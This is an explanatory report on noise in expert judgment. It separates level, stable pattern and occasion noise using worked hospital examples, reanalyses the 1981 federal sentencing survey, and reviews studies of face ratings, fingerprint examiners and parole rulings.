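# Pattern noise and occasion noise in expert judgment, and what repeat readings of the same case reveal

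## Error, disagreement and the parts of noise

Noise is unwanted variability in judgments of the same case. For example, doctors may reach different diagnoses for the same patient, and underwriters may set different premiums for the same risk. Researchers have studied such disagreement for decades under various names, but the vocabulary now in wide use comes from *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Two of its terms describe disagreements that look alike. Stable pattern noise comes from lasting differences in how people react to particular cases. Occasion noise is temporary variation within one person, who may judge a case one way today and another way next month. This report uses "rater" for anyone who gives such judgments, including examiners, readers, observers and reviewers,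 and keeps "judge" for judges in court.

### Bias and scatter

Suppose three doctors each estimate how many days a newly admitted patient will stay in hospital. They answer 6, 8 and 10, and the patient goes home after 7. Their errors are −1, +1 and +3 days. The average error, +1 day, is the bias, which means that the doctors as a group overestimate the stay. Noise is the scatter of the three answers around their mean of 8. Statisticians measure scatter by the variance, the average of the squared distances from the mean (here 4, 0 and 4, which average 2.67). The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is measured in days, here about 1.6.

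Squaring makes the two kinds of error add up exactly. The doctors' squared errors are 1, 1 and 9, and their average, 3.67, equals the squared bias (1) plus the variance (2.67). Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, write the rule for their fellow cancer specialists as mean squared error = bias² + noise². In Nesterak's interview, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman called the equation trivial yet extremely important because it puts noise on the same footing as bias. High and low errors do not cancel. Vasant Dhar's review of *Noise* in the Los Angeles Review of Books describes two felons who both deserve five years but receive three and seven, so both sentences are wrong even though their average is right.

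Measuring bias requires knowing the true value, but measuring noise does not. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe four teams at a shooting range. One team's shots cluster on the bull's-eye, another's cluster off to one side, and the other two teams' shots scatter widely. From the back of the targets, where the holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not, an observer can't tell which of the two tight clusters is on target but can still see how much each team's shots scatter. Similarly, in the hospital example, the bias can't be calculated without knowing that the patient left after 7 days, but the standard deviation is still 1.6 days.

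This matters because many professional judgments have no answer to check against. A prison sentence is an evaluation, and no later event proves it correct. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, notes the book's own restriction that the error equation does not apply to evaluative judgments, since error presupposes a true value. Measuring scatter requires only several judgments of the same problem. An organisation can therefore run what the book calls a noise audit, in which it gives identical cases to employees who do the same job and measures how much their answers vary. Nesterak recounts that when Kahneman and his co-authors audited insurance underwriters, executives had expected differences of about 10 percent, and the audit found about 55 percent.

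Noise is a property of a set of judgments, so nobody can single out the answer of the doctor who said 10 and call it noise. The word "unwanted" also limits the definition. Kahneman, in the same interview, confined the idea mainly to organisations that want to speak with one voice, and said that no one should want all film reviewers to agree.

### Level noise and pattern noise

System noise is the unwanted variability in judgments of the same case by raters whom an organisation treats as interchangeable. Dividing it into parts takes more than one case, so the example now adds two more patients, each seen by the same three doctors.

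| Estimated days | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Doctor's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Doctor B | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Doctor C | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Patient's average | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The right-hand column shows each doctor's general tendency. A expects short stays and C expects long ones. The standard deviation of the three averages, about 0.8 days, is the level noise, which is the variability between raters in their average judgment. Level noise can be very large. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of American asylum cases, assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. Dhar's review describes this sort of gap between lenient and severe judges as bias, which is reasonable for each judge taken individually. Across the whole court, the spread of the judges' individual biases is noise, and only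 the part they all share is bias of the system.

The doctors' general tendencies do not account for everything in the table. The judgments for Patient 3 average 8 days, and Doctor A averages one day below the group, so A's expected judgment for this patient is 7. A said 6, and the remaining −1 is a pattern error. The pattern errors are 0, +1 and −1 for A, +1, −1 and 0 for B, and −1, 0 and +1 for C. They sum to zero along every row and column, as Hai-Jew reports from the book, but their squares do not. Pattern noise is the standard deviation of these errors, which is calculated from the squares. Statisticians call it an interaction between rater and case.

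In an interview published as The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), Sunstein gives examples that distinguish differences in level from differences in pattern. Judge Smith is strict about granting benefits and Judge Jones is lenient, so they differ in level. Judge Williams is reluctant to grant benefits for depression or anxiety but not at all reluctant for chronic pain, while Judge Johnson is the reverse. Williams and Johnson differ in pattern, though they might well grant the same number of claims in a year.

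The parts combine as squares:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

The sum is exact in the table. The variance among the three doctors is 0.67 for Patient 1, 0.67 for Patient 2 and 2.67 for Patient 3. The average is 1.33, to which level noise and pattern noise contribute 0.67 each. Standard deviations do not add up in this way (0.8 and 0.8 give about 1.15), so the "share" of noise from one source has to mean its share of the variance. In a table this small, the doctors' averages also include some chance variation, which the full variance model has to remove.

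The calculation leaves out the bottom row. Patients 1, 2 and 3 average 4, 6 and 8 days because some patients are sicker than others, and a good rater should register that. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) had people label statements as plausible or implausible, and first defined pattern noise as the standard deviation of the cases' averages, the equivalent of this row. By their own arithmetic, a hundred statements would have a pattern noise of about 0.49 if everyone agreed that the same sixty were plausible and the rest were not. They saw the problem and proposed using the standard deviation of the cases' own standard deviations instead. As written, that formula can miss real disagreement, because it gives zero if raters split evenly on every statement.

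Pattern noise divides once more. Doctor A's estimate for Patient 3 was a day shorter than A's general tendency would predict. Perhaps A always expects patients of this kind to recover fast, and would say 6 again next month. That is stable pattern noise: a rater's case-specific deviations that would recur if the rater saw the same case again. Or perhaps A was in a hurry that afternoon and would say 7 or 8 on another day, and then the deviation belongs to occasion noise, the variability in one rater's judgments of the same case that comes from passing causes. The equation has the same form as before:

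pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

In this scheme, occasion noise is part of pattern noise, so the useful comparison is between occasion noise and the other part, stable pattern noise. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 135,000 reviews of grant applications, instead treats level, pattern and occasion noise as three parallel kinds. Its example of pattern noise is a reviewer who is consistently harsher than peers on quantitative proposals, which is stable pattern noise. This difference in usage causes no problem within one paper, but it does when a reader compares figures across papers. If raters saw each case only once, as in the 1981 sentencing study that the book relies on, the estimate of pattern noise includes occasion noise.

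### The same things under older names

Researchers in medicine, forensic science and psychology measured these quantities long before 2021, and most of the evidence is in their terms. Those terms usually name a comparison between judgments, while the book's terms name a source of variation. Translating between them requires identifying which sources can make the judgments being compared differ.

| Older term | What the investigator compares | Noise that lowers the score |
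|---|---|---|
| Intra-observer agreement, intra-rater reliability, repeatability | One rater's judgments of the same case at different times | Occasion noise |
| Inter-observer agreement, inter-rater reliability, reproducibility | Different raters' judgments of the same case | Level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise |

Repeatability and reproducibility are terms from the science of measurement. Repeatability is how closely repeated measurements agree under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when conditions change, the most familiar change being a different operator. In human judgment, repeatability usually refers to the same examiner judging a case again, and reproducibility to different examiners judging the same case.

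Agreement and reliability are related but different, though authors often use the terms interchangeably. Agreement is how close the judgments of a case are to one another. Reliability, as Hesselberg and colleagues explain for its usual measure, the intraclass correlation, is the proportion of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between cases. A reliability of 0.75 means that three quarters of the variance comes from those differences and one quarter from something else. The same doctors, just as noisy, would therefore have a lower reliability on a ward where every patient needs about the same length of stay. Ordinary correlations ignore differences in averages, so two doctors' estimates can correlate perfectly even if one is always two days higher than the other.

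Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, connect the book *Noise* to a line of psychological research that began in 1955. Researchers in that tradition show one rater many cases that differ on a list of features, then fit an equation that predicts the rater's judgments from those features. They call the part the equation captures the rater's "judgment policy" and the remainder "inconsistency". Doherty and colleagues match judgment policy to stable pattern noise and inconsistency to occasion noise.

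The match is useful but loose. A policy includes everything a rater does consistently, but much of that is common to all competent raters, and only the parts that differ can make them disagree. The remainder also includes any consistent reaction to a feature that the equation omits or handles badly. In one study that Doherty and colleagues describe, sixteen insurance managers judged job candidates, and the correlation between equation and judgment ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 on new cases. Taken literally, that makes between half and four fifths of a manager's variance inconsistent, but some of that variance must come from flaws in the equation. They also dislike the word "noise" for differences in policy, which in their view "often reflect the grounds for honest differences of opinion". This objection is about whether the variability should be removed and doesn't affect the arithmetic.

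The terms are most easily confused where the book's vocabulary meets the older one. For *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025) searched the medical literature for studies of noise and grouped the fourteen qualifying studies by type of noise. Their introduction defines level noise as inter-rater reliability and pattern noise as intra-rater reliability. Both definitions are wrong, though the symmetry of one kind of noise between people and one within a person is appealing.

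Suppose that Judges Williams and Johnson each grant half of all claims, and that each would decide every file the same way if it came back a month later. They have no level noise, because their averages are equal, and no occasion noise, because each is consistent. But they disagree about depression and chronic pain, so inter-rater agreement is poor. Disagreement between raters can include level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise, and here it is all stable pattern noise. Intra-rater reliability is unaffected by this noise, because a rater's level and settled reactions are the same at both readings. Comparing a rater's two readings of the same case therefore measures only occasion noise, provided that the rater has not changed in some lasting way between them.

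The confusion probably starts from an ambiguous phrase. Writers often describe pattern noise as variability in a single rater's responses to particular cases. Dlugos and colleagues shorten this to the variability of a single professional's decisions, which sounds as if the professional changes their mind. The original idea is that a rater departs from his or her own average on some cases more than other raters do, and may do so every time. The word "inconsistency" is also ambiguous. Wahid and colleagues, whose equations are correct, describe pattern noise as "inconsistencies in handling specific cases", whereas Doherty and colleagues use inconsistency to mean occasion noise.

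Dlugos and colleagues also print a table of the book's definitions, in which pattern noise is an interaction between rater and case, so the review contains two incompatible accounts. This inconsistency affects how the review classifies studies. One of the fourteen, on critical care, found that some physicians ordered many interventions and others few, regardless of the case. That is level noise by definition, but the review classifies it as stable pattern noise. Two of the reviewers assigned the types by matching what each study described to the book's definitions, so each label rests on their reading. Their counts (eight studies with level noise, five with stable pattern noise, three with occasion noise) are therefore weak evidence about which kind is common in medicine.

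## Stable pattern noise, or lasting disagreement over particular cases

Doctor A put Patient 3's stay at 6 days, one day below the 7 that A's general tendency and the patient's average would predict. Suppose that A could estimate the same stay many times, on different days and with no memory of earlier answers, and that these estimates averaged 6.4. Then −0.6 days of the deviation recurs, and the other −0.4 belongs to the day on which A happened to answer. The recurring part is A's stable pattern error for this patient:

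stable pattern error = rater's long-run average for the case − case average − rater average + overall average

For Doctor A and Patient 3, the error is 6.4 − 8 − 5 + 6 = −0.6. Stable pattern noise is the standard deviation of these errors over all raters and cases. It measures the part of the rater-by-case interaction that remains after averaging over occasions.

Subtracting the rater's average removes level noise, and subtracting the case average removes whatever all raters do alike. If all three doctors overlook that Patient 3 lives alone and can't go home early, their average comes out too low, but the shortfall won't show up in any measure of noise. It is a bias confined to one patient. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein give such errors their own term in the error equation, the variance of case biases, and use racial discrimination in sentencing as the example.

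Differences in skill are harder to separate out because they are part of the pattern errors. Kahneman and his co-authors imagine a forecaster with crystal-ball powers that nobody knows about. Her forecasts often depart from the average, and would do so in the same way if she repeated them, so anyone who lacks the outcomes will count her accuracy as pattern noise. The same problem arises when a coach, a physician and a psychologist assess the same athletes, because each knows one side of the question better than the others do. Only outcomes can show whether a deviation that persists in a repeat test is a mistake.

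### Sixteen cases and 208 judges

*Noise* bases its account on a measurement from Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, the first national survey of American federal judges on sentencing disparity. Interviewers visited 264 district judges in late 1979, and the sentencing analysis covers 208 of them. Each judge read sixteen invented cases made up of seven facts: bank robbery or fraud, the offender's age, criminal record, role as principal or accomplice, plea or trial, sum of money, and either use of a weapon or membership of a criminal organisation. Every fact took one of two extreme values, such as no prior arrests or twelve arrests with four convictions, and the researchers balanced these values across the cases to estimate the effect of each. The judges could combine prison, supervision and a fine as they liked, but *Noise* concentrates on prison time.

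Kahneman and his co-authors use an illustrative table of sentences to show what a pattern error is. The average sentence in the table is 7.0 years, and Judge 3 averages 5.0 years, which is 2.0 below that. The average sentence in Case C is 3.7 years, so Judge 3 would be expected to give 3.7 − 2.0 = 1.7 years. Judge 3 instead gives 4 years, a pattern error of 4 − 1.7 = +2.3 years. The sentence is close to the case average because the judge's general leniency and unusual harshness in this case nearly cancel.

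This subtraction assumes that a lenient judge takes the same number of years off every sentence. *Noise* says in an endnote that this is probably wrong and that severity is more likely proportional. If Judge 3 gives five sevenths of the usual sentence, the prediction for Case C rises to 2.6 years and the pattern error falls to 1.4 years. The additive method may therefore count some ordinary differences in severity as case-specific disagreement, though the endnote adds that the original report gives no way to find out how much.

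*Noise* puts system noise in the study at 3.4 years and level noise at 2.4, which leaves about 2.4 for pattern noise. The 1981 paper gives none of these figures and instead reports shares of variance, with 45 percent due to the cases, 21 percent to the judges' averages and 34 percent to interactions. Clancy and colleagues attributed the interactions mostly to judges reacting differently to a feature of the case, and partly to features that change one another's effect for every judge. Kahneman and his co-authors therefore counted 11 of the 34 percentage points as variance due to the cases.

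The paper's table suggests that they should have left them where they were. It gives the cases a sum of squares of 49,735. Dividing that by the 3,328 sentences gives 14.9, which matches the variance of 15 that *Noise* calculates from the sixteen average sentences. So the 45 percent already contains every difference between the case averages, including those that arise from combinations of features, and the whole 34 percent is disagreement over particular cases. Dividing the sums of squares in the other rows by 3,328 gives larger figures than the book's.

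| | Share of variance in *Noise* | Years in *Noise* | Share from the 1981 table | Years from the 1981 table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level noise | 21% | 2.4 | 21% | 2.7 |
| Pattern noise | 23% | about 2.4 | 34% | 3.4 |
| System noise | 44% | 3.4 | 55% | 4.3 |

On the recalculated figures, pattern noise is clearly the larger part, with about 61 percent of the variance in system noise.

The data don't show how much of the pattern noise is stable, because each judge saw each case only once. Kahneman and his co-authors treated all of it as stable, an assumption they called "certainly optimistic". They argued that experienced judges have settled ideas, and that the opposite extreme is absurd. If all the pattern noise were passing, two sentences given by the same judge in the same case would differ by 2.8 years on average (3.8 years on the recalculated figures). That is hard to believe, but it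 is much weaker evidence against a mix of stable and passing noise. An even split of the variance would still imply an average difference of about 2 years, and nobody asked the judges to sentence the same cases again.

The study contains some evidence that the patterns were not random. Sixteen cases can differ from one another in fifteen independent ways. If the judges' case-specific deviations were pure chance, each way would account for about a fifteenth of the 34 points, or 2.3. Differences in how judges treated robbery as against fraud accounted for 11.7, and differences over the criminal record for 4.8. The other four features that Clancy and colleagues list accounted for between 1.0 and 2.3 each, no more than chance would give. A judge who was hard on one robber therefore tended to be hard on the next. Later in the interview, Clancy and colleagues also asked the judges how much each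 fact ought to matter. The answers agreed closely with the sentences, with correlations above 0.9 in some comparisons. But the judges did all of this within about ninety minutes, and a judge who was angry about bank robbery only that morning would have been just as consistent.

Any passing influence on a judge on the day of the interview had already affected the sentence, so the figures from Clancy and colleagues include the judge's instability over time, though not as a separate component. It is therefore doubtful that the figures understated real disparity because this instability was not measured, as Clancy and colleagues thought.

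### Where lasting patterns come from

The sentencing results point to the simplest cause, which is that raters weigh the same facts differently. Judges differed more over how serious robbery is compared with fraud than over anything else about the cases. Kahneman and his co-authors give the example of recruiters who see identical ratings of job candidates but rank the candidates differently every time, because one cares most about leadership and another about communication.

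The evidence that *Noise* ranks highest also concerns how judges weigh information. Researchers who studied American bail decisions built a statistical model of how each of 173 judges used the available information, then had every model decide the same 141,833 cases. Differences between the models in overall leniency accounted for 7 percent of the variance, and case-specific differences for 26 percent. Because a model always decides the same case the same way, *Noise* treats the 26 percent as entirely stable. But a model fitted to a limited number of past decisions also picks up chance patterns in them and applies these as consistently as the judge's real preferences, so the figure is probably somewhat too high.

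Raters can also weigh the evidence identically but differ in how much of it they require. Suppose two examiners agree exactly on the strength of the evidence in ten cases, rated from 1 to 10, but one declares a match from 6 upwards and the other from 7. They disagree only on the case of strength 6. One examiner therefore says "match" slightly more often, and this level noise makes up a tenth of the variance between them. The other nine tenths is pattern noise, because the whole disagreement falls on one case. Personal thresholds of this kind are important among fingerprint examiners. Level and pattern noise thus describe how disagreement is distributed across raters and cases, and a single habit of judgment can contribute to both.

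Some reactions are even more personal. *Noise* mentions a defendant who looks like the judge's daughter, and a student's life story that reminds one reader of a relative who kept failing and another of a friend who turned out well. Kahneman and his co-authors expect such associations to last, because the same case would have brought the same people to mind a week earlier. They contrast this with a newspaper article about drug use that is fresh in the reader's mind, which will affect the judgment today but be forgotten in a fortnight. They admit that there is no sharp line between the two. Their expectation is reasonable, but they base it on invented examples.

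Clancy and colleagues looked at another source of disagreement, the judge's purpose in sentencing. They asked each judge to name the main goal of the sentence in four of the sixteen cases. A majority chose the same goal in only three cases. Judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to give longer terms, and those who hoped for rehabilitation shorter ones. But the judges named their goals after setting the sentences, so some may have chosen a goal to justify the sentence.

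### Private taste

Faces are a hard test for the idea that such disagreement is error, because people differ about them steadily and seem entitled to. Psychologists long stressed agreement about faces, since one panel's average ratings closely match another's. *Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) showed that this match is little evidence of agreement between individuals. Eighty raters whose ratings correlate at only 0.10 with one another will still produce averages with a reliability of 0.90. Low agreement between two individuals is also little evidence of lasting disagreement. If two raters' judgments correlate at 0.40, and each rater's own judgments a week apart also correlate at 0.40, then everything stable in the ratings is shared and the rest is inconsistency.

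Hönekopp therefore had people rate the attractiveness of photographed faces on a seven-point scale, then rate them again a week later in a new random order. With two ratings of each face from each rater, the variance can be divided into shared taste (differences between the faces' averages), private taste (a rater's repeatable departures from those averages), differences in the raters' general generosity, and instability. Private taste is the same thing as stable pattern noise. The first experiment used 77 white faces and about thirty raters. The second used 60 Asian, Black and white faces and 31 raters from the same three groups, so that private tastes could differ more. The third used 54 faces and 100 students.

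| Share of variance in ratings | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 34% | 26% | 33% |
| Private taste | 33% | 33% | 26% |
| Raters' general level | 13% | 15% | 19% |
| Instability | 21% | 25% | 23% |

Private taste was about as strong as shared taste, and it exceeded instability in each experiment, though not by much in the third. Raters who remember last week's answers look more consistent than they are, so these shares overstate stability a little. Even after Hönekopp averaged each person's two ratings to reduce the instability, in groups of thirty to fifty raters nearly every face was ranked close to the top by one rater and close to the bottom by another.

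A rater who gives every face low marks may like the faces less or may just use the scale differently. In the third experiment, raters who gave higher marks also looked at the faces slightly longer (correlations of 0.23 to 0.31), so some of the difference in their marks probably reflected a real difference in liking.

Hönekopp's reanalysis also shows that the percentage attributed to private taste depends on how much the cases differ. Private taste made up 84 percent of the combined private and shared variance among faces of middling attractiveness, but 35 percent among the most and least attractive faces. The amount of private taste was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.64 and 0.68 points squared, but the faces in the second group differed more in attractiveness. Shares from an audit built on sixteen deliberately extreme criminal cases should therefore not be applied to an ordinary court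 list, where the cases may resemble one another more.

Other researchers have found that the balance between shared and private judgment depends on what people judge. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, found that private taste was much stronger for abstract art than for faces. Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024), in *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, found that shared variance was larger when people judged plainly visible traits, such as masculinity, and private variance was larger when they judged trustworthiness. Most professional questions are more like judging trustworthiness.

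*Noise* reports experiments by Alexander Todorov's group at Princeton that are closer to professional work. Online participants rated faces for trustworthiness twice, a week apart. Differences between the faces accounted for 18 percent of the variance. Stable pattern noise made up the largest share of the rest, followed by level noise and then occasion noise. Stable pattern noise was again the largest component when participants rated how severely they wanted to punish the defendants in ten personal injury cases. The researchers called this "consistency without consensus". The participants were paid internet workers with no legal training, so the result shows that people can disagree consistently about punishment. It leaves open how much trained judges do so.

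Much of the individual part of a person's judgment seems to come from experience. Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a twin study which found that differences in taste for faces come mostly from experiences unique to each person, and that even identical twins disagree.

### Is it error?

Hönekopp objected to researchers who dismiss private taste as random noise, and for faces the objection is surely right. Someone who always prefers one face to another has made no mistake, and no one else has to live with the preference. The point also extends to professional work. An expert's lasting deviation from colleagues may reflect better knowledge, or what Doherty and colleagues called honest differences of opinion. The deviation is measured against the group's average, and there is no special reason to think the average is right. *Noise* acknowledges that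 a deviation from it "may in fact correct an injustice". Clancy and colleagues, who favoured sentencing guidelines, wrote that judges already seemed to follow their own guidelines, and that official ones would replace one kind of order with another.

The reply is that the comparison with faces fails because defendants, unlike people deciding whose taste to follow, do not choose their judge. Two defendants with the same file, randomly assigned to different judges, can expect sentences that differ by 3.8 years on the estimate in *Noise*, or about 4.9 years on the recalculated one. It does not help the one who gets the longer sentence that the judge is sincere or would give the same sentence again next month. The law treats judges as interchangeable, and nobody consented to be sentenced under one judge's private view of fraud.

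The claim that disagreement carries information is stronger, but random assignment wastes that information. Suppose Patient 3 goes home after 6 days, as Doctor A predicted, while B and C predicted 8 and 10. A patient who draws one of the three at random faces an average squared error of (0 + 4 + 16) / 3 = 6.67. If all three doctors gave their average of 8, the squared error would be 4. If the hospital found out that A was right about such patients and everyone followed A, it would be zero. Diverse judgments help when somebody combines them or checks them against results, but a patient who sees one doctor once gets neither benefit.

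Criminal sentences have no true value to check against, so the complaint about pattern noise has to be about fairness, which makes it stronger. Reasonable judges differ on whether fraud deserves as much prison as robbery, and no data will settle the question. A legislature or a sentencing commission can settle it openly and for everyone, though it may do so badly. If the question is left to whichever judge is assigned, both answers are in force at once, and chance decides which one applies to each defendant.

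Because stable disagreements recur, people can find them, trace them to a feature such as the type of offence, and argue over them. The professionals may not accept the result, however. Kahneman told Nesterak that judges regard their own sense of justice as the measuring instrument and resist whatever would make them more uniform. He said that when the American federal guidelines stopped being binding in 2005, noise returned to roughly its earlier level and the judges were happier.

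## Occasion noise, or disagreement with one's earlier self

Doctor A's estimate for Patient 3 fell 0.4 days below A's own long-run average for that patient. The shortfall is an occasion error:

occasion error = rater's judgment on one occasion − rater's long-run average for the case

Occasion noise is the standard deviation of these errors over all raters, cases and occasions. A change in judgment counts as occasion noise only if the case stays the same, so a doctor who raises an estimate because the patient has developed a fever is not showing it. The cause of the change must also be temporary, so that the rater's later judgments scatter around the same average as before.

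### Moments, sessions and drift

Some temporary causes, such as an interruption or a lapse of attention, affect a single judgment. Others last for a session, as when a doctor who slept badly expects the worst for every patient that day. There is no sharp line between the two. In Contagious' *Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony on the blind spots of judgement*, Kahneman suggests that the brain's efficiency fluctuates, so performance is highly correlated from one moment to the next but much less so over longer periods. If so, a rater who sees a case twice in one morning will usually look more consistent than one who sees it again a month later.

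Psychologists who design questionnaires have the same problem. Schmidt, Le and Ilies (2003) distinguish random response error, which varies from answer to answer, from transient error, which comes from a person's state on the day. The usual measure of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, depends on how well the answers within one sitting agree. Someone in a low mood answers many questions gloomily, and this agreement raises alpha as if the mood were a lasting trait. Schmidt and colleagues found transient error in measures of all three kinds of trait they examined, especially emotional traits, and concluded that alpha overstates reliability.

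A one-day study of raters can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the three doctors have no lasting differences, and each would average 4, 6 and 8 days for the three patients. On the day of the study, A is optimistic and subtracts a day from every estimate, while C is pessimistic and adds one.

| Estimated days | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Doctor's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A (optimistic that day) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
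| Doctor B | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Doctor C (gloomy that day) | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 |

Level noise comes out at 0.8 days, and pattern noise at zero, because the doctors differ by the same amount for every patient. Yet all of this apparent level noise is occasion noise, and next month A may be the gloomy one. If each rater judges n cases in one session, then on average:

apparent level noise² = lasting level noise² + session noise² + momentary noise² / n

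Session noise is the standard deviation of the shifts that affect all of a rater's judgments in a session. Momentary noise is the standard deviation of errors that are independent from one judgment to the next. Adding cases reduces the effect of momentary noise but not of session noise.

The scheme in *Noise*, which places occasion noise inside pattern noise, therefore suits momentary errors better than moods. In the 1981 sentencing survey, each judge was interviewed only once, so moods on the day may account for some of the apparent differences in severity. Some session effects also shift certain judgments more than others. A tired radiologist may miss small tumours but still catch large ones, and in a one-day study, part of that effect would appear as pattern noise.

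Drift, unlike occasion noise, is a lasting change in how a rater judges. If Doctor A reads new research on early discharge and from then on estimates a day less, A's long-run average has moved, and later estimates will scatter around the new average. Researchers who compare an estimate from before the change with one from after it can mistake drift for occasion noise. The boundary between the two depends on the period studied, since six months of overwork is temporary in a career but lasts throughout a three-week study.

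### Three hard cases

Suppose a radiologist reads a scan as normal, forgets it, and months later notices a small shadow on the same scan. If the radiologist is no more skilled than before, the change is occasion noise rather than progress, even though the second reading is correct. The shadow was just as visible the first time, and the radiologist could miss it on a third reading. A radiologist who would notice it in 70 percent of fresh readings would give conflicting answers in 42 percent of pairs of readings (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

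If the radiologist has taken a course on such shadows between the two readings and now notices 95 percent of them, up from 70, the rise is drift. One pair of readings can't distinguish drift from luck, since "normal" followed by "abnormal" is possible either way.

Kahneman distinguishes noise from bias caused by learning something about the case. In his example, reported by The Conversation, a fingerprint analyst who has only the print to look at calls it a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another. Kahneman counts that as noise. If the analyst changes the answer after hearing that the ballistics evidence points elsewhere, Kahneman counts it as bias, since the information pushes the judgment in a known direction. But both labels can apply to the same events. If analysts hear such information on some days but not on others, it biases each judgment it sways and also makes the judgments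 vary for a reason unrelated to the print.

Borderline cases raise a different difficulty, because either answer may be defensible. An examiner might declare a match when the evidence seems to have a strength of 6 or more out of 10, and their impression of any print might vary by up to half a point from day to day. They would never declare a match for a print of strength 2. They would judge a print of strength 6 to be below the threshold about half the time, so two readings of it would disagree about half the time. Their impressions vary equally for both prints, so the overall rate of self-disagreement depends on how many prints lie near the threshold.

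Sibony argues in a McKinsey Quarterly interview that when two doctors give different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong, but this doesn't hold for a borderline fingerprint if the evidence supports "match" and "inconclusive" equally well. Changing between those answers is still unwanted, because what happens to the suspect then depends on the day of the examination. But a yes-or-no answer exaggerates the change in the examiner's view, which would look small if the examiner reported the strength of the evidence as a number.

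### Whether anything here is random

Each of these judgments had causes, such as a bad night or where the eye happened to fall first, so a critic may object that "noise" is only a name for causes that nobody has looked for. *Toward nonprobabilistic explanations of learning and decision-making* (Szollosi, Donkin and Newell, 2022) makes a related argument about psychology in general. It analyses what people must do to solve a repeated gamble with unknown odds, and concludes that explanations based on randomness and sampling can conceal essential steps, in which people form and test hypotheses. By the same reasoning, calling the difference between Doctor A's two estimates noise may hide the reasoning that produced it. A may have said 6 days on one day after assuming the patient had family at home, and 8 on another after assuming the opposite.

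Scientists disagree about how much of this variability is random. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, argue that flawed inference is a major reason behaviour varies when the stimulus stays the same, and that many models overlook it in favour of noise in the brain. *Noise in Cognition* (2024) defends nearly the opposite view, that the brain uses randomness to explore alternative hypotheses and that noise is central to human intelligence. Wang and Wilson, in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, studied choices between a familiar option and an unknown one. They attributed up to 86 percent of the variability to random sources, meaning only that the stimuli did not explain it, and more than 14 percent to deterministic sources, which depend on the details of what people saw.

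Occasion noise is defined relative to what an organization knows and what it wants to count, so it does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. Physics determines how a coin lands, but a coin toss is still a fair way to choose ends in football, because neither captain can predict the result and nothing about the teams affects it. Similarly, a hospital that doesn't know why Doctor A's estimates vary has to treat the variation as unpredictable. If it discovers that A's estimates are a day too long after night shifts, it can correct for that, and the remaining noise will be smaller.

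Whether variation in judgments counts as noise depends on which factors are supposed to influence them. If researchers proved that hot weather adds a month to prison sentences, the effect would be fully explained but would still be noise, because temperature is no reason to keep someone in prison.

Szollosi and colleagues' argument does hold against anyone who uses noise as an explanation. Saying that a doctor's estimates vary "because of occasion noise" only repeats that they vary. Kahneman told Nesterak that bias is a psychological mechanism that explains events inside an individual, whereas noise is a statistical phenomenon. A hospital that has measured its occasion noise knows how large the problem is but still has to look for the causes.

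### Weather, football and the order of cases

Researchers can look for some of these causes in records of ordinary work, without showing anyone the same case twice, by using what economists call a natural experiment. They need a condition, such as temperature, that changes from day to day or hour to hour and is unrelated to which cases come up. If the cases decided on hot and cool days are alike on average, a difference in the decisions must come from something about the days.

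*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies of this kind about judges. Judges ruled more harshly after their college football team lost, when sleepy after the change to daylight saving time, and on hot days, though other researchers have disputed the heat finding. They were more lenient to defendants on the defendants' birthdays. Another study found longer sentences for defendants who shared the judge's first initial. That effect would count as stable pattern noise rather than occasion noise, because the initials would still match next month.

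The order of cases can matter too. At the Queen Elizabeth piano competition, the pianists' randomly assigned starting positions influenced the juries' rankings. The direction of order effects varies. In one group of asylum courts, judges were less likely to grant asylum to applicants they heard earlier in the day. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, describe the effects of mood, fatigue and weather on sentencing as "modest but detectable".

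### Parole and the meal break

The best-known study of this kind is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days while presiding over parole boards. The judges had 22.5 years of experience on average and heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and for lunch divided the day into three sessions. The study reported that about 65 percent of rulings favoured the prisoner at the start of each session, and almost none did by the end.

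Danziger and colleagues controlled for the gravity of the crime, earlier imprisonments, time served and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation plan, and the pattern remained. Every judge ruled for prisoners more often at the start of a session than at the end. They suggested that a run of decisions tires judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Rulings for the prisoner took longer (7.4 minutes against 5.2) and had longer written verdicts (90 words against 47). But the researchers did not measure mental fatigue or mood, and since the judges ate in every break, they could not separate the effect of food from that of rest.

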